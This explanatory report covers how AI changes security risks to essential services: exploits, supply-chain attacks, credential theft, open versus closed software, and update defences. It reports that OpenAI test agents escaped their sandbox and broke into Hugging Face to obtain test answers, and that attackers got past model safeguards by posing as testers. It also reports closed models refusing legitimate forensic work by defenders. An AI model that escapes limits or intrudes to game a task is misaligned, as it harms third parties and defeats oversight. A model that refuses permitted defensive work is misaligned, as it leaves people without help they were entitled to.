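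The most serious known campaign targeted firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) describes how attackers combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The firewalls' management page runs on PHP. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. At that organisation, the attacker decrypted a stored password and tried to log in to every user's account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. The researchers who found the campaign saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

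Palo Alto Networks had also linked the flaws to an attack on a European government body but withdrew that claim on October 25, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

By mid-November, ITPro could report only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. The true number of break-ins may be higher, because one version of the attack only reads the server's memory, which can contain passwords, and leaves no malicious program for investigators to find.

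The number is probably low mainly because the exploit has to be adapted to each target, since the layout of a server's memory depends on its exact software. AI can do this too. In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three models, all open-weight, failed, including one that worked for more than 20 hours. This was a small test by a company that sells AI security tools, but it suggests that the protection many servers had in October depended on attackers not having the best models.

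### Attacks on industrial equipment

On August 19, 2026, five US agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens S7 controllers at critical infrastructure sites across the country. These are level 1 devices in the Purdue model, which do things like start a pump or close a valve. SC Media reports that the sectors most at risk include energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies did not name the attackers.

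According to a security executive's summary of the advisory, the attackers find controllers with public scanning services, then use AI to write attack scripts and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. Another executive says many of these controllers are connected to the internet and have outdated software and weak passwords. The agencies warned of equipment damage and safety incidents, but SC Media's report doesn't describe either happening at a plant.

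The attackers use AI as a tool against exposed equipment rather than exploiting flaws in AI software, so a waterworks that had never installed an AI product could still be a victim. The advisory is therefore evidence that AI makes breaches more likely, but it is not evidence about the danger of relying on shared AI components.

The security company Frenos tested how well AI models plan such attacks. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks its 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The ten models received information about an industrial system, such as one that monitors water treatment, and a goal to achieve. Their success rates for complete plans varied enormously:

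| Type of model | Share of attempts that produced a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Three top commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Three other frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low-scoring ones were less capable or refused more often. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores.

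Nobody carried out the plans on a real plant, and Frenos says some of them left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. A 90% score therefore doesn't mean nine out of ten attacks would work. Frenos also says the tests don't show AI choosing targets or attacking them without human direction. In January 2026, attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and identified its monitoring system, but they failed to break into the controls.

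Mother Jones cites a report that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Elon Musk's AI company to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They bypassed some of the models' safeguards by describing the targets as harmless test systems.

### Who gains?

One clear advantage for defenders is that they often get the best models first. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected companies and government agencies early access and can monitor what users do. In the PHP case, defenders knew about the flaw 67 days before the first recorded attack. Without AI, they might not have found it, but an attacker might not have either.

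The best closed models may have only a short lead over open-weight ones. According to Mother Jones, open-weight models have trailed them by about 6 to 12 months, and users can remove the open-weight models' safeguards. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models on a small web application with 15 known flaws and found that the gap in discovering flaws was narrow and closing fast. They also complain that closed models' safeguards, which are meant to stop attackers, can block defensive work.

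Better scanning could eventually leave software with fewer flaws. Until then, attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, so an operator who installs the fix late may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. As developers find and fix more flaws, slow operators are exposed more often.

The benefits therefore depend on how quickly an operator installs fixes. In the earlier example, a hosting company that needs one day is safe from both attackers, while the water company is safe from neither. The water company also has more trouble catching up. A security executive told SC Media that a utility may have one person who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Testing an update on industrial equipment can also interrupt the service.

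Faster updating also risks installing malicious releases. The second malicious LiteLLM release came out on the same day as the PHP fix, so an operator who automatically installed every new release would have received both.

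## Why could a breach do more harm as AI grows more capable?

The harm from a breach depends on what the intruder can reach and how soon someone stops them. As AI improves, people connect it to more systems and supervise it less, so a breach of the same software can do more damage.

### Early warnings

Early warnings were mostly about theft. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted that as leading AI projects improved their technology, they would attract increasingly skilled attackers, including governments. They feared that a reckless or malicious group might steal very advanced AI and be the first to use it. Theft could also intensify races between developers and leave less time for safety checks.

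In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) added that such projects are unusually hard to protect because they depend on so many components and suppliers. They expected attackers to target the suppliers too. One reader replied that AI developers also build their tools from public code repositories that hardly anyone polices.

The research agenda *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI* (2023) examines what a hacked AI system could do where it is already running, which depends on what the system controls. It lists losing control of an AI with strong hacking skills as a separate threat and predicts that this will become more likely with future models.

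This argument is about global catastrophes, not a blackout in one city, but it also applies to a utility because a more capable AI system is a more valuable target and is likely to control more.

### More credentials in one place

An AI assistant that answers questions about a company's files needs permission to read them. The assistant's maker often stores that permission as a token, alongside its other customers' tokens. Someone who breaks into the maker's systems may therefore be able to use those tokens to read many companies' files.

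An attacker breached Vercel, an American company that hosts websites, through an AI tool called Context.ai. A Vercel employee had connected the tool to a work account and given it full read access to a Google Drive, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover*. Trend Micro reports that the attacker stole tokens from Context.ai around March 2026 and used one to enter the employee's Google account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and began listing settings, which can include keys, stored by customers who had probably never heard of Context.ai.

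A breach at OpenCode in October 2026 shows the danger of storing many credentials in one place. OpenCode is an open-source AI agent for programmers. Its developers also run a hosted service, Console, where teams can store their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On October 16, attackers got into an old part of Console that the company was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. The attackers did not breach the open-source tool, so people who used only the tool were not affected.

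Some victims found unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars on their AI accounts, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed were compromised, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to return lost credits. OpenCode called the incident a distillation attack, meaning that the attackers wanted the models' answers to train their own model, but outside experts doubted that anyone had shown this. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in.

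Each customer's loss depended partly on the spending limits it had set. A company with a $500 monthly limit at each of three providers could lose at most $1,500 in a month. Without limits, the loss depends on how fast the thief spends and how soon someone notices. When a provider blocks a stolen key, every legitimate program that uses the key also stops working. If a hospital's assistant relied on it, staff would lose the assistant until someone installed a new key.

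People tend to give an AI tool more access when it can do more with it, so a breach can expose more. A stolen API key also becomes more valuable as models improve, since the thief can use it to run a stronger model. Capability isn't the only cause, though. Password managers also concentrate credentials, and a stolen one can do just as much damage. Nobody has to give an AI tool a whole Google Drive or an unlimited budget, either.

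### Agents that act faster than people can check

An AI agent can do harm if an attacker hijacks it, for example by hiding instructions in something it reads. OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes flaws, since fixed, in a widely used coding agent. The flaws allowed settings in a malicious code repository to run commands on a developer's machine and steal API keys.

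An agent can also do harm without an attacker if it pursues its task in a way nobody intended. The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

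The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them. The companies' disclosures give a fairly detailed picture of how far they got:

| | What the agents did at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Access | Ran code on 41 data-processing machines, gained administrator-level access, copied four private code repositories and read five customer datasets |
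| Changes | Started programs of their own and altered one private code repository |
| Effect on the public | No sign of altered public models, datasets or software packages |

Most of the details in the table come from OpenAI's technical report. According to the report, the agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it was never merged or released. The finding about public models comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face later said, in an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the names and files of the five datasets suggested a link to the test.

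Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the busiest day had 7,677, an average of one every 11 seconds. The agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters in less than 13 hours.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes the company's view that the weaknesses were familiar and that a skilled person could also have found them. The agents succeeded by trying a huge number of paths and replacing each one that failed. Most of their actions failed, and the successful steps were hard to spot among the thousands of failures.

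OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the same kind of test on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop it. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the incident until July 20. It has since acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

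Suppose an agent at a water company had permission to change pump settings and worked at the pace of that busiest day. If staff took half an hour to notice a problem, the agent could have made 160 changes by then, while a person who spent five minutes on each would have made six.

The incident is weak evidence about how often this will happen. OpenAI had chosen an aggressive test and reduced the safeguards, and it says the protections on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who found that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was only a simulation. An attacker who hijacked such agents to cause damage might not be so careful.

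### What altered models could have done

Altered files on Hugging Face could have harmed people far beyond the company. Among newer repositories, Qin and colleagues found an OpenAI model file with 7.2 million downloads a month, or about 10,000 an hour. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. If an attacker had replaced a file that popular for that long, users would have downloaded the altered version about 600,000 times. As with LiteLLM, it would have reached fewer machines than that.

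The harm would have depended on what the attacker changed. Malicious code in a pickle file could have stolen credentials from each machine that loaded it. A backdoor in the weights would have been slower to cause harm but much harder to find. A utility might have adapted the model, tested it and used it for months before the trigger appeared.

It is unclear whether the agents could have done any of this. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they obtained write permissions and read a stored object containing 136 keys, but that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 other operations. An attacker with permission to change some of the company's source code would still have needed further steps to control its customers' models.

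Security researchers had previously found more direct routes. Wiz found that it could overwrite other Hugging Face customers' ready-to-run software packages because all customers shared one store with badly set permissions. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* describes another weakness that the security company HiddenLayer found in a service meant to make models safer by converting them to the safetensors format. An attacker could have used this weakness to hijack the models people submitted and spread malicious ones.

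### Forgetting how to work without AI

A breach does more harm if people can't keep the service running while the AI is down. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches remotely. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. The outage would have lasted longer if nobody had known how to do that.

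AI could erode such skills gradually. Suppose 10% of a control room's staff leave each year, and their replacements learn to work only with the AI. After seven years, fewer than half of the staff would know the manual method, and those who did would be out of practice.

More reliable AI could make a breach more harmful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who rarely take over lose the skills they need when automation fails. Suppose a system fails five times a year and staff take two hours to restore service each time, for a total of ten hours of downtime. A more reliable system fails only once a year, but the staff are out of practice and need 24 hours, so total downtime rises. If regular drills kept the repair time to six hours, the more reliable system would reduce downtime.

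There is little evidence that advances in AI have already made breaches more harmful to essential services. CISA and its partners warn of this risk but give no measurements.

Security teams are an early example of such dependence. Hugging Face said that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so it used AI. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because it involved real attack code, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Models also refused to help OpenCode's team during its breach. Both teams eventually found a model that would do the work, but a small utility might not have one ready.

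Older software or a second model can often serve as the fallback instead of a person, and drills can preserve the skills that matter most. Operators therefore largely control whether dependence on AI makes a breach worse, although drills and spare systems reduce the savings expected from the AI.

### Weights that nobody can take back

A company can't cancel a stolen copy of a model's weights the way it can replace a stolen key. Copying the weights can also be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored as one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief with a steady connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours, even if the model took months to train.

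The thief could then run the model without paying the developer or being monitored, and could train away its safeguards. The danger to essential services is mostly indirect. A stolen model could give criminals hacking skills that only the best closed models have shown so far, such as adapting the PHP exploit to a new target.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), of the American research organisation RAND, studied how developers could prevent the theft of AI model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company, Irregular, reports that the study identified 38 ways to attack and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The study proposed five levels of security to match these attackers. A newer RAND report finds that the knowledge of how to train such models is harder to protect than the weights because it is more widely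 spread among people and systems.

Open-source software is one way attackers could breach an AI company. On March 31, 2026, attackers hijacked Axios, a popular library for web requests, and one of OpenAI's automated build systems downloaded and ran the malicious version. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026), that system had access to the certificate that marks OpenAI's Mac apps as genuine. With the certificate, the attackers might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT, but OpenAI concluded that they probably did not get it.

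In May, the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign breached GitHub, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to Notebookcheck. The attackers were mainly after credentials and source code, but a developer's credentials could also help an attacker reach a model's weights.

Stolen weights may matter less than they seem to, because open-weight models tend to catch up, leaving a thief with only a temporary lead, and the largest models need expensive hardware to run. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by collecting its answers in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax was doing this to Anthropic's models, and that it redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release.

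The theft argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can download them. Better security at the leading AI companies would therefore protect a utility from attackers with stolen models, but not from attackers with open-weight ones. If a closed model can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't yet do, preventing its theft might still delay attackers by several months, which would allow operators to install more fixes.

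### Why harm might not grow

Capable AI can also limit the damage. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorted through its security alerts. AI agents then analysed the attack in hours, which would normally have taken the company days. If attackers become ten times faster but defenders also notice and stop them ten times sooner, the attackers get no more done than before. AI can also find flaws before an attacker uses them and help with recovery, for example by identifying which credentials to replace.

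Harm also depends on an agent's permissions. A highly capable agent that can only read one folder can leak only that folder. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that, once inside Hugging Face, the agents relied almost entirely on credentials the systems were built to accept and permissions those systems had already granted. Narrower permissions would have stopped many of those steps, however capable the agents were.

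The harm from a breach can depend more on the attacker's goals and on what the compromised systems are connected to than on how advanced the AI is. The older NotPetya attack disrupted hospitals, banks and shipping without AI. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved some of the most capable agents ever tested, but it did not stop any essential service.

This argument is right about what limits harm, but it assumes organisations know which permissions they have granted. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, yet its systems allowed more than they should have. Few human attackers would patiently try thousands of paths to find such a mistake, but capable agents do, so they are more likely to exploit a permission that someone granted by accident years ago.

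Small organisations will also benefit less from faster defence. A small water company may have nobody to respond to an alert at night, and it may not know that its AI tool holds credentials for important systems.

Physical damage also limits what AI can do for defenders. AI may help an operator rebuild a database in an hour, but a replacement for a large power transformer can take more than a year to arrive. If attackers reach equipment they can damage, stopping the attack quickly matters much more than recovering quickly.

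## Is open AI software less secure than closed software?

Open code is not clearly less secure than closed code, and security varies more between individual developers than between the two approaches. The security of open weights is harder to judge. An operator that runs a model on its own machines avoids some failures, but attackers can download the same model, and nobody can recall it. Code and weights need separate answers because a programmer can often find and correct a faulty line of code, which isn't possible with weights.

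### The case for open code

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but not a whole system. Supporters of open source apply the same reasoning to software, since a program that relies on secret code for its security becomes insecure once the code leaks.

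*Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) argues that code rarely stays secret for long. For example, the code of Diebold's American voting machines leaked and turned out to be badly written. Outsiders also find flaws in closed programs without seeing the code, and then only the producer can release a fix. Users of open code can write their own fixes, as OVHcloud's engineers did for eight old versions of PHP.

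Mitchell, Jernite and Delangue extend this argument to AI in Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They argue that in a closed project one company has to find each flaw, confirm it, coordinate the response and distribute the fix, so nobody else can help if it falls behind. They add that keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out what a program does from its compiled form, the version that computers run. Much of the old software inside industrial equipment is closed and no longer maintained, so these tools could expose flaws that nobody will fix. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which gives it an interest in the debate.

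### Who reads the code?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough readers, each bug will be easy for someone to spot. But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Even in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review, flaws in the original code typically lasted at least 2.6 years.

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from the first release of a package with a given flaw to the first release without it. The average was between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the type of package, and in most cases it had risen in recent years. These figures make the problem look worse than it is because they include the time before anyone noticed the flaw. Finding an old flaw therefore raises the average, even though it makes the software safer. The study included no closed software for comparison.

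The shortage of maintainers is a more serious objection. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Sonatype's finding that the number of actively maintained open-source projects fell by 18%. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies to help maintainers handle the large volume of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Closed vendors pay their programmers, but customers can't easily check how much of the programmers' work goes into security.

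### Attackers read it too

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its code in April 2026 because AI had made it so easy to search public code for flaws. Its co-founder Pumfleet called this "not a perfect solution" but said staying open would put customers' data at increasing risk. FOSS Force, an open-source news site, dismissed the move as security through obscurity. The forum software company Discourse (2026) agreed the danger was real but kept its code open.

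Secrecy probably helps a service like Cal.com more than it helps software that customers install, because attackers never receive a compiled program to study. However, the code Cal.com already published remains available, so attackers can still read any part of the current code that hasn't changed since then.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, showed that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that after 10,000 hours of testing an open program, an attacker needs 1,000 hours to find a remaining flaw, and that this time grows in proportion to the testing. If the code had been secret and this had made everyone work ten times more slowly, the same testing would have achieved only as much as 1,000 hours did on the open program. An attacker who could read the code would then need 100 hours to find a flaw, but one without the code would need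 1,000, the same as for the open program.

Keeping source code secret changes the balance between attackers and defenders if it slows one more than the other. A closed vendor's own testers can still read the code, which favours closed software if the vendor pays for enough testing. AI that can analyse compiled programs reduces that advantage.

Open projects have another weakness, which is that a fix is often public before users can install it. Schoen (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, measured the delay for flaws that the team reported in three open-source browsers between 2019 and 2021:

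| Browser | Average days from report to public fix | Average days from public fix to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 | 25 |
| Firefox | 17 | 21 |
| WebKit, the core of Apple's Safari | 12 | 61 |

An attacker who read WebKit's code therefore had about two months, on average, to exploit a flaw before users received the fix. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes to shorten this period.

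Some companies now keep fixes private for longer. Saini of OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, describes services that develop fixes in secret and give them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. One is Athena, which the security company Chainguard launched in June 2026 with members including Cisco. Early access gives attackers less time to study a fix before members install it, but a small utility outside the scheme has to wait for the public release.

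VulnCheck reported in July 2026 that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws found by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That was three months before the PHP emergency, and even a small share could include a flaw in software as widely used as PHP.

### What the comparisons show

Project Zero's figures seem to favour open code. Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix the flaws it reported, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. But the Linux figure covers only 25 flaws, and openness may not explain the difference. Fixes for WebKit, which is also open source, took 73 days, while those for Chrome took 30. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slow partly because it releases most fixes once a month. Project Zero also publishes flaws after a deadline, usually 90 days, so developers may fix them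 faster than they fix other flaws.

Older data on 17 widely used programs, including Windows XP, Firefox and Oracle's database, supports the same conclusion. In early 2009, the median open-source program had no patch for 17.6% of its published flaws, compared with 30.4% for the median closed one. Closed programs varied widely, even at Microsoft, which had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched but about two-thirds of those in its web browser and email program. The developer's policy mattered more than whether the code was open. The flaws in the open programs were also somewhat less severe, but that difference could be due to chance.

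Ransbotham found that attackers target open-source software more often than closed software, according to *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020). This supports the worry that attackers benefit from reading the code, although more attacks don't necessarily mean more harm.

All these comparisons predate the AI tools that now find large numbers of flaws, and none compares open AI frameworks with closed ones. They are reasonable evidence that openness alone makes no large difference to security, but weak evidence about AI software in 2026.

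### Why CVE counts mislead

In the first half of 2026, Linux had 2,308 new CVE entries, Microsoft 843 and Apple 284, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing*. Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman attributes the gap to differences in reporting. He says Apple and Microsoft request CVE numbers only for flaws they consider serious, while open-source developers often have to report everything because they can't know how people use their code. The kernel team must also assign a CVE number to every vulnerability it knows of or lose the right to issue the numbers, as LWN's *Why is the kernel so special?* explains.

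A CVE count measures the flaws people have found, most of which now have a fix. Suppose two programs each start with 400 flaws, and their developers find and fix 300 in the first and 50 in the second. The first program has six times as many CVE entries, but it has 100 flaws left while the second has 350. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in a computing society's magazine, warns that judging developers by such counts also gives them a reason to stop looking for flaws.

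Closed vendors' flaw counts can also jump because more flaws are being found. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. Microsoft credited AI with finding more flaws. The increase in Oracle's count is unlikely to mean that its software became nearly five times less secure in a year.

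### What operators gain from open weights

An operator or outside researcher who has a model's weights can run tests that a hosted model's customers can't, such as searching the weights for signs of a backdoor. These tests miss some backdoors, but the operator at least knows that the model won't change afterwards. Pedhapati and colleagues say that some hosted models become worse at security work without notice, and that an older version sometimes does better.

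A local model can also work without sending patient notes or network plans to another company, and its supplier can't switch it off. In June 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disabled customers' access to it because the US government had placed export controls on the model. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The model was back in use by July, but a hospital that depended on it would have had to find a replacement immediately. A provider's mistake can also affect all its customers at once, as happened with CrowdStrike's closed-source update.

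An operator that hosts its own model has to secure and update the inference server, which a provider would otherwise do. Servers such as vLLM and Ollama have both had serious flaws. A small organisation that neglects its server could easily be less safe than one that pays for a hosted model.

### What open release costs

Developers protect closed models mainly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model can train away the refusals and run it without the classifiers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls removing the safeguards "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs says in the same article that copies people have already downloaded will never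 get classifiers.

A provider can replace a faulty hosted model for every customer at once, but people with downloaded, adapted or renamed copies have to replace those copies themselves.

Attackers use open-weight models. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) describes a case that Palo Alto Networks' research team reported in July 2026. An attacker sent one command, and an agent running on a DeepSeek model looked for targets, obtained exploits and used them without further instructions. The attacker had first tried coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI but used them only for minor tasks. Closed models' safeguards therefore seem to obstruct some attackers, although others get past them by pretending to be defenders.

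The danger of a release depends on what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do before. A model weaker than those already available adds little danger. The critical releases are the first open-weight models that match the best closed models at hacking, which experts told Axios in July were only months away.

### Why defenders needed open models in 2026

Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The security team instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. They ran it locally, so the credentials in the attack records never left Hugging Face. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

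The AI researcher Andrew Ng reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from his team too. During the October breach at OpenCode, AI models helped at first but began refusing when the investigation reached possibly malicious code. The Korean broadcaster SBS reports that OpenCode then gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions.

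Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue said that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Another co-founder, Thomas Wolf, takes a similar view, according to The Stack. AI companies reply that they have to limit access to their strongest models because criminals would use the same abilities. The analyst Shrenik Kothari, quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, wants providers to control who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone or removing the safeguards.

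Vetted access works only if it arrives in time. OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that only a few hundred organisations have such access and that nobody can predict which others will be attacked. It concludes that open models may be the only realistic option for most organisations.

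These cases show that refusals can get in the way when time is short, but not how often this happens. They also come from technology companies, whose staff are better able than a small utility's to set up a large model during an attack.

### Choosing between open and closed

An operator can judge a product's security risk better by how quickly its developers fixed earlier flaws, and whether someone will still be fixing flaws in five years, than by whether its code is open. Open code has an advantage if the operator, or a company it hires, could take over repairs. A closed product with good support may suit an operator that can't arrange this.

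Operators should distinguish the risk of releasing a model from the risk of using it. Once a model is public, attackers can use it whether or not a hospital runs a copy. The harm they could do with it is a reason for developers and governments to be careful about releasing it, but it gives the hospital little reason to avoid it.

A hospital's choice between a local and a hosted model depends mostly on its data, its staff and how long it could manage without the model. If it has people to maintain a server, a local model is a good choice for patient notes or for work that must continue when the internet is down. A small water company that uses AI only to draft letters is probably better off with a hosted model, because it would lose little in an outage and the provider handles the updates.

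An operator can also use a hosted model every day and keep an open-weight one for emergencies. Hugging Face advises defenders to test such a model before they need it. Operators should also check where the model comes from, since the House chairs' proposed limits on Chinese models could prevent some of them from using GLM 5.2. Those that can't run a large model could apply for vetted access in advance or hire a security firm that already has a suitable model.

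## Which defences work, and who must apply them?

Operators can try to keep malicious code out, stop an intruder from reaching other systems, or keep the service running when the AI fails. The last two often give a small operator more protection for its effort, because they work against flaws nobody has found yet. The law, however, places most duties on companies that sell software, and few on the volunteers who write shared components or the small operators that use them.

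### Fixed versions

Developers can "pin" a dependency, which means accepting only one exact version of it, so that a malicious new release doesn't reach them automatically. However, pinning helps much less if it covers only direct dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months. In projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, pinning the direct ones was useless or even increased exposure to malicious updates. About 26% of the GitHub projects in the study's data were that large.

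This happens partly because of how npm handles conflicts. If a program pins a library to version 1.2 but one of its components requires version 1.3 or later, npm installs both versions, and each can bring in further unpinned packages.

Lock files avoid the problem only for a project's own builds. In another simulation, He and colleagues pinned the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen packages. Malicious updates then spread nearly 30% less on average, and the reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass on their full set of pinned dependencies. These results may not apply to Python, where package managers normally install only one version of each package.

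Locking package versions isn't enough for an AI system. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an add-on trained for one version of a model may not work with the next, and that a prompt may depend on the exact format of a model's answers. Package managers don't track these dependencies. An operator should therefore record the model, prompts and software as one set, and keep the last set that worked.

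### Waiting before updating

Operators eventually have to update, and a malicious release is most dangerous before anyone has examined it. Many package managers can now ignore any version younger than a chosen age, such as seven days. If the registry removes a malicious release within that week, operators who have set the delay never install it. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that have added or improved this feature since September 2025, including pip and npm.

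*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites the developer William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, attackers had less than a week before someone stopped them. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 and, according to Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns*, the hijacked versions of Axios. The fake PyTorch package of 2022 was available for about five days, so blocking it would have required a longer delay. Ten attacks are a small sample, and a short delay does nothing against malware that stays hidden for a month.

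Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* notes that the Trivy attack was different because the attackers also moved old version labels to malicious code. Developers can avoid this by identifying components by fingerprint instead of version label.

The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays urgent fixes. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* describes a flaw announced in March 2026. Attackers tried to use it on decoy servers within 20 hours and first stole data from one within 25. An operator who waited seven days to install the fix would have been exposed to these attacks for about six of them.

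A delay therefore needs exceptions, which some package managers allow. But attackers can call a malicious release an urgent fix, so an operator should make an exception only if an independent source, such as CISA, confirms the flaw and the fixed version.

Critics also doubt that delays will keep working. The blogger insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, objects that the figures from past attacks may not hold once everyone waits. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait rely on others to take the risk. The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 partly supports them, since an engineer discovered it only after installing the package. But security companies also scan new releases and can detect an attack without waiting for a victim.

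Paterson would prefer registries to hold every release for a few days before anyone can install it. Registries could tell the project's maintainers about the pending release, so someone with a stolen credential could no longer publish without their knowledge. Urgent fixes would still need a faster route.

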